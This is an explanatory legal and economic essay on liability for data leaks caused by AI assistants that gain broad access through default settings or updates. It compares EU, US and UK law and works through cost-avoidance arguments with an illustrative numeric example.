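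Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that the critics were "screaming for more regulation". Parts of the Act don't apply yet, so she can fairly say that nobody knows how well it will work. But the Act imposes duties and fines without giving an injured person a right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison with an exploding charger isn't perfect either, because the new product liability rules would already cover an AI product that burned down a house. The rules leave out losses that are least like fire damage, such as stolen designs.

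### Design defects in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states differ. Many draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that treats design defects separately from inadequate warnings. Under its test, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, and California allows either approach.

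An unsafe default fits the *Restatement*'s test well because the alternative design is the same assistant, switched off or given narrower access until somebody turns it on or widens its access. A plaintiff often has to pay experts to show that an alternative was feasible, but here the vendor may have already built it, as Microsoft did with Recall and with Claude in Europe.

The alternative must also save more than it costs. Suppose leaving an agent off by default costs a firm $2,000 a year in administrators' time and lost usefulness, and cuts the yearly chance of a $300,000 loss from 1% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.006 × $300,000, or $1,800, so the vendor narrowly wins. If the chance fell to 0.3% instead, the saving would be $2,100 and the plaintiff would win. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so expert witnesses could dispute them.

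Under the *Restatement*, a vendor that can reasonably design a risk out of a product generally has to do so, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place isn't a substitute. This limits how far a vendor can defend a default by pointing to its notices.

The vendor could also argue that the customer chose the setting. A useful comparison is *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a New York case in which a reversing school bus injured a driver. Her employer had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, partly because of the noise. The state's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It reasoned that a product sold without an optional safety device might not be defective if the buyer knows the product well and is actually aware of the device, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks.

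An administrator who studied an AI agent's settings and turned off human approval resembles the bus company, but one who never learned that a setting existed does not, because the buyer must actually be aware of the safety device. On this reasoning, "misconfiguration" is a good defence for settings the customer chose but a poor one for settings that arrived in an update. No court appears to have applied the case to AI defaults, and courts in other states don't have to follow it.

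### The economic loss rule

Even a plaintiff with a good argument about design may lose because of the economic loss rule, under which a buyer generally has to rely on its contract, not product liability law, to recover purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that chartered oil tankers sued over faulty turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The US Supreme Court applied maritime law and rejected the product liability claims. It reasoned that commercial parties can divide such losses in their contracts and that, without a limit, manufacturers could owe vast sums to everyone who lost money.

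The engineering company would probably fare no better in most American states than in Europe, since it still has its designs and has lost only sales. Tom's claim for his photos is less certain. A plaintiff can recover for damage to "other property", but American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as property damage.

Maria would usually need a physical injury or a different kind of claim. She might do better against her employer. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a medical centre for negligence after thieves took their personal data from its computers. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect data it had required employees to provide, and that the economic loss rule did not block the claim.

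### Is software a product in the United States?

American courts haven't agreed on whether software is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible property, but they can include other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. Other courts have asked whether the particular feature that allegedly caused the harm is more like a physical product's design or more like speech.

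*Garcia v. Character Technologies* became the best-known test of product liability law for AI. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the chatbot service Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A complaint about which files an assistant may open by default would qualify as a product claim under that distinction, because it concerns the app's design.

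The case can't resolve the question, however. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, and the defendants also settled four other cases. Judge Conway's ruling was an early decision by one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned a death, to which the economic loss rule doesn't apply.

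Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. A company that uses an AI system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, so a customer that left a default unchanged would probably not be liable. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it.

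Legislators were still proposing new liability rules in autumn 2026:

- Senate negotiators discussed making companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for federal courts, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.
- Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
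- Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

Trahan's proposal may be the most relevant to inherited access, because the clients and colleagues whose data an assistant reads are third parties. The Hawley-Murphy bill responds to concerns about agents that attack other people's systems, but its definition of "operator" still matters to customers, since a broad one could include a firm whose assistant does something harmful under settings the firm never chose. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so none of these proposals is certain to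 become law.

### Britain's review

Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. Parliament wrote the Act for physical goods, so it may not cover software supplied online. The new EU directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, though Legal 500 notes that Northern Ireland may have to implement it under its post-Brexit arrangements.

The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, published proposals on 8 October 2026. According to its *Product liability*, they would cover software and AI systems, let people claim compensation for destroyed data and for damage to property used both privately and professionally, and let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then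 have to legislate.

The 1987 Act, like the EU directive, has a single test for defects, which is whether a product is as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. Courts consider both the design and any warnings, so an unsafe default could be a defect if the Act covers the software. But a manufacturer has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product, which is a serious obstacle for claimants when the default arrived in a later update. The Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products, and the details will matter a great deal for defaults added by updates.

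The government may go further on security failures. In its budget of 28 October 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). It hasn't decided whether that means a right to sue, new duties for vendors or both. BSA, the software trade body, has opposed making vendors liable in this way, arguing that it would stifle innovation. The Law Commission's proposals concentrate on harm to individuals, whereas the government's plan responds partly to business losses, such as those from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The plan could therefore cover the kind of loss that product liability law leaves Tom's firm to bear.

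## Who should bear the risk?

Under current rules, Tom's accountancy firm and its insurer bear most of the loss from the €3 million leak. Lawyers and security researchers were arguing about whether this is right long before AI assistants existed. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 pieces of writing on liability for insecure software, the oldest from 1967, and found little sign of agreement even on basic questions, such as whether claims should rest on product liability or negligence.

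### Vendor, customer or both

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) made the best-known official case for holding vendors liable. It said that too many vendors "ship products with insecure default configurations" and use their market position to disclaim liability. The Biden administration wanted Congress to restrict those disclaimers and to put responsibility on whoever was most capable of preventing harm, rather than on end users. The security writer Bruce Schneier said in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he had been advocating this since at least 2003.

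Desai and Riedl (2025) similarly warn in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the more people treat software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. A vendor could then argue that the assistant, not the vendor, chose to open the file.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the opposite position. It gives the end user final responsibility for the decision to rely on the service, and the only responsibility the provider cannot avoid is for "serious bugs". In an office suite, that user corresponds to the customer, which knows its own files and decides who may open them. The argument fits Annex C, since Microsoft could not have known that a document with that name listed 400 people's pay. But in the paper, the user takes on responsibility by agreeing to the service's terms,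 and an update can add an assistant without that agreement.

Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) argues that neither the vendor nor the owner of the network should bear the whole cost. Of the texts that Hamin and colleagues reviewed, 40 discussed whether the law should take account of the customer's conduct, such as failing to install a fix. Nine of those endorsed the idea and two criticised it.

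Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He worries that if liability depended on blame, everyone involved could point to the agent's autonomy to avoid it. Both criteria favour holding Microsoft liable for EchoLeak. They conflict for Annex C, because the firm could have fixed the permissions but Microsoft has far more money.

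Juries may not divide fault as neatly as these proposals do. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes three mock jurors who considered a case about a leaked manuscript. Each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system itself. Software can't pay damages, so someone else has to bear its 15%. If the deployer does, as an employer would for an employee, its share rises to 55%. If the victim does, she recovers €15,000 less on a €100,000 loss.

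With an embedded AI feature, it isn't clear who the deployer is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer with the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent is probably in control of it. Microsoft and Tom's firm both have some of that power. When the vendor switches the feature on and nobody at the firm has changed the setting, the vendor looks more like the deployer.

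### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between these positions without first deciding who is to blame. The law should try to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) concludes that accident costs should generally fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, they should fall on the party that can most easily correct a mistake in assigning them, by paying or persuading the right party to act.

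The vendor is often the party that can prevent harm from a default setting at the lowest cost, because it can change the setting for every customer at once. If the harm comes from a forgotten salary file, that party is usually the customer. An assistant switched on by an update can involve both a default setting and a forgotten file.

When it is unclear which party could have avoided the loss more cheaply, there is good reason to place the risk on the vendor initially. Microsoft has a contract with every customer and could offer a discount to firms that first review their permissions. Tom's firm can't pay Microsoft to redesign Copilot, and thousands of customers would find it hard to organise a joint offer.

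Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish two ways to protect a right. Under a "property rule", anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a "liability rule", they can take it without asking and pay damages that a court or another public body sets. An assistant that stays off until an administrator accepts it follows a property rule, while one that starts on at best follows a liability rule, with compensation if something goes wrong.

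Liability rules are most useful when asking permission first would be impractical. A vendor can easily ask an administrator, whereas a court would struggle to set damages for the exposure of Maria's diagnosis. That favours asking first, although an administrator's consent is not the same as Maria's own.

### Penalty defaults

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed party dislikes, rather than follow the usual approach of applying the term most parties would have wanted. The better-informed party then has to reveal what it knows in order to negotiate a different term. Ayres and Gertner called this a "penalty default", where "default" means a legal rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise, not a software setting.

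Their main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft. The English court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had not known what was at stake. This rule gives a miller who has a lot to lose a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

When an update switches on an assistant, the vendor and the customer each know something the other doesn't. The vendor knows what the feature can read, which other companies process the text and which attacks worked in testing, while the customer knows where it keeps medical records. At present, if neither says anything, the feature comes on and the customer bears most of any loss. This penalises the party that knows less about the change and gives the vendor little reason to explain it.

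A better penalty default would make the vendor bear losses caused by the new access until it has described the change and an administrator has accepted it. The vendor could easily avoid this liability by asking for permission. Once an administrator had accepted, the customer would bear losses from its own bad permissions. A customer with unusually sensitive files would have to tell the vendor about them to get a higher limit on liability than the ordinary one.

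Vendors could try to get around such a rule by adding a sentence to their general terms, so the acceptance would have to be separate and specify what the assistant can read. Some administrators would still click "accept" without thinking, as people often do with approval prompts. But the firm would at least have had a chance to check for files like Annex C first.

### A worked comparison

As an example with invented figures, suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and each faces an expected loss of €2,000 a year from an assistant with broad access, or €2 million in total. The vendor could spend €400,000 a year to ship a narrower default, which would prevent 60% of the losses. Alternatively, every customer could spend €1,500 a year to audit its permissions, which would prevent 80%.

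| Measure | Total cost | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower vendor default | €400,000 | €1,200,000 | €800,000 |
| Audits by all customers | €1,500,000 | €1,600,000 | €100,000 |
| Both | €1,900,000 | €1,840,000 | −€60,000 |
| Narrower default that also costs each customer €1,000 in lost usefulness | €1,400,000 | €1,200,000 | −€200,000 |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider in the first comparison, even though the audits prevent more harm. Narrowing the default and auditing is worse than doing either alone, because a narrower default leaves less harm for an audit to prevent. Shared responsibility therefore shouldn't mean that everyone takes every precaution. A customer with an exceptionally high expected loss, such as a hospital facing €20,000, should still pay €1,500 for an audit after the default changes, because it would prevent another €6,400 in losses.

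The last row reverses the result: the narrower default does more harm than good if it makes the assistant less useful by €1,000 a year per customer. Audits become the better option once the lost usefulness passes €700 per customer, and above €800 the narrower default isn't worthwhile at all. Either amount may be only about a day of an accountant's time. Whether the vendor is the cheapest avoider therefore depends on how much customers value the access, as well as on who controls the setting.

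But the calculation assumes that every customer must keep the narrower setting. Suppose that 200 customers lose €4,500 each in usefulness and the other 800 lose €125 each, again an average of €1,000. The 200 can each restore broad access by spending €100 on an administrator's time. They give up the protection, but the other 800 still avoid €960,000 in losses. Subtracting the vendor's €400,000 cost, the 800 customers' €100,000 in lost usefulness and the €20,000 spent on switching leaves a net gain of €440,000.

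A default that customers can easily change is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent restriction. The default would work less well if the 200 customers didn't notice the setting or the vendor made it hard to find.

An audit benefits a customer only if its expected loss is more than €1,875. A firm whose expected loss is above that, but which estimates it at €1,800, will skip an audit that was worth doing. Hardly any firm can estimate its expected loss that precisely, especially in the month the assistant arrives.

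### Safe harbours and the 2023 strategy

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it can show it met a defined standard. The 2023 strategy proposed one for vendors that develop and maintain their software securely. It would draw on the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Under the strategy's implementation plan, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, the Office of the National Cyber Director would hold a legal symposium on possible approaches.

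In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes that a vendor always be liable for flaws that put its product below a minimum standard. The standard would be based on known defects, such as those in a list kept by the MITRE Corporation. For subtler flaws, a vendor that followed good development practices would be protected from liability. Dempsey argues that existing frameworks can't serve as the minimum because they cover how a company works, not whether its product is safe.

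For inherited access, the minimum standard could cover cases like BodySnatcher, where every customer's connection used the same secret credential. It could also require software to enforce any block the customer has set. ServiceNow filed BodySnatcher under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category on MITRE's list. Legislators could use that category as a starting point for treating excessive access as a defect, though they would still have to define how much is excessive.

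An AI safe harbour should require more than a good development process, because a vendor could follow every step of one and still let its assistant search everything the user can open. NIST's framework mentions choosing secure default configurations, but the safe harbour should require something more specific, such as keeping new access off until an administrator accepts it.

Just Security reports that many writers prefer a negligence standard to strict liability, which would hold a company liable however careful it was. They argue that code will never be free of bugs, so it would be unfair to punish a company for flaws it couldn't have prevented. That is a reasonable defence for an obscure coding error, but not for a default setting, which the vendor chose and could have set differently.

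The 2023 plan did not lead to the law its supporters wanted. Attackers had exploited Progress Software's file-transfer product in a huge data theft. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported in 2024 that the company had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and planned to claim the full $15 million on its cyber insurance policy. Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) found that tort law still generally doesn't make developers pay for economic losses from bad code.

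The next administration changed direction. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the US cyber strategy of March 2026 departs from the earlier effort to shift liability towards developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) adds that the government had already reversed its stricter security requirements for software suppliers. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "address liability" in the same sentence as it promises to reduce companies' compliance burdens. That sounds more like relief for companies than a new duty on vendors. The bills now before Congress come from legislators rather than from this strategy.

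### Objections to charging the vendor

Vendors would probably raise their prices if they were liable for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its model. Under some conditions, making the provider liable raises its fees but leaves investment and profits unchanged. Liability could then change who pays for accidents without improving safety.

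Tom's firm already pays for the risk, though, through its losses and insurance premiums. In the worked example, a liable vendor that kept broad access would need to add €2,000 to each customer's price. With the narrower default it would need to add only €1,200, with €400 covering the change and €800 the remaining losses. A safer competitor could therefore charge less and win customers, at least if those customers didn't miss the broader access. Buyers could also see in the price a risk they now have to guess at.

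A flat price rise would still be unfair to customers who keep their permissions in order, because they would pay for folders that others forgot to restrict. Vendors could charge less to firms that complete a permissions review, much as insurers do. Calabresi and Melamed treat such questions of distribution as separate from efficiency. A legislator might reasonably prefer a slightly less efficient rule if it spared small firms from ruin.

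Liability may also slow vendors down. An article in Lawfare accepts the concern that producers will take fewer chances and innovate less, but suggests comparing the security benefit of each required process with its cost. For defaults, the delay could be small, because a vendor could still release the assistant on the same day to every customer that wanted it. Only customers that hadn't answered would wait. Some of them would miss a useful tool for months, and the comparison should include that loss.

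A large claim threatens a small vendor more than a big one. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *The Biden Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift* that the prospect of massive liability might discourage companies with few resources from innovating. Hamin and colleagues discuss exempting small companies or giving them simpler standards. But a ten-person company's email assistant can read the same inbox as Microsoft's, so a full exemption would leave the small company's customers with all of the risk.

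Musser would instead limit who can sue. Developers would owe a duty like that of a doctor or lawyer, but only to customers they have a contract with, or something close to one. This would avoid ruinous claims from everyone affected by a single fault. Tom's firm could sue, but Maria probably couldn't, so she would still depend on data-protection law.

Musser also objects that most liability proposals cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Under these proposals, the small Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian hackers used to spread NotPetya could be held liable, although it could hardly have stopped them. CrowdStrike would not be liable for its faulty update, because no attacker was involved. The same limit would exclude Annex C and the confidential-email fault, so these proposals would be a poor model for inherited access.

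Vendors have reason to worry about careless customers. Alston & Bird (2023) pointed out that the 2023 strategy left unclear who would pay when users caused a security problem, and that technology companies can't control everything users do. But Jane Chong's 2013 Lawfare series, *Bad Code*, argues that ordinary users are so bad at security that the country can't rely on them to demand better software.

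*Operational Agency* (2026) draws a more useful distinction, based on whether a user deliberately got around a developer's robust safeguards. If so, the harm may fall outside the developer's responsibility. An administrator who never saw a setting, as in the school bus case, would not have done this. The paper would also treat developers as knowing about any risk identified in their own system's logs or internal assessments.

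Making the vendor pay for all losses can also work badly. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, used an economic model to compare this policy with security standards and with making vendors pay customers' costs of installing fixes. In the model, liability for losses did not improve overall welfare when attackers often struck before a fix existed. Making vendors pay part of the installation costs worked best in that situation if those costs weren't too high.

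The model predates AI assistants, and cloud vendors now install most fixes themselves. But an assistant that arrives by update creates similar work for customers, who have to review their permissions. If the vendor in the worked example had to pay for all 1,000 audits, it would owe €1.5 million, so it would have a strong reason to spend €400,000 on a narrower default instead. It would owe the audit costs whether or not a leak happened, so nobody would have to prove what caused one.

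The hardest problem for any rule based on losses is proving what caused them. Brandon Pugh, in the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, worries that real breaches are messy and that claimants could exploit the ambiguity to pursue good and bad companies alike. It may be unclear, for example, whether an employee opened a file directly, the assistant found it, or an intruder used the employee's account.

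*Acting with AI* (2026) replies that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If the vendor's product kept no usable record of what the assistant opened, a court could presume that the assistant caused the leak. If the vendor provided good logs and the customer switched them off, the customer should lose that presumption. This gives both sides a reason to keep the records that would settle the dispute, which would also help an honest vendor.

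Insurers could help enforce such a rule, but only if the vendor faces liability that it can insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the scope of liability determines how far insurers can regulate AI developers. As long as customers bear most of the losses, their insurers have the best reason to ask about default permissions, but those insurers can only ask each customer to change its own settings.
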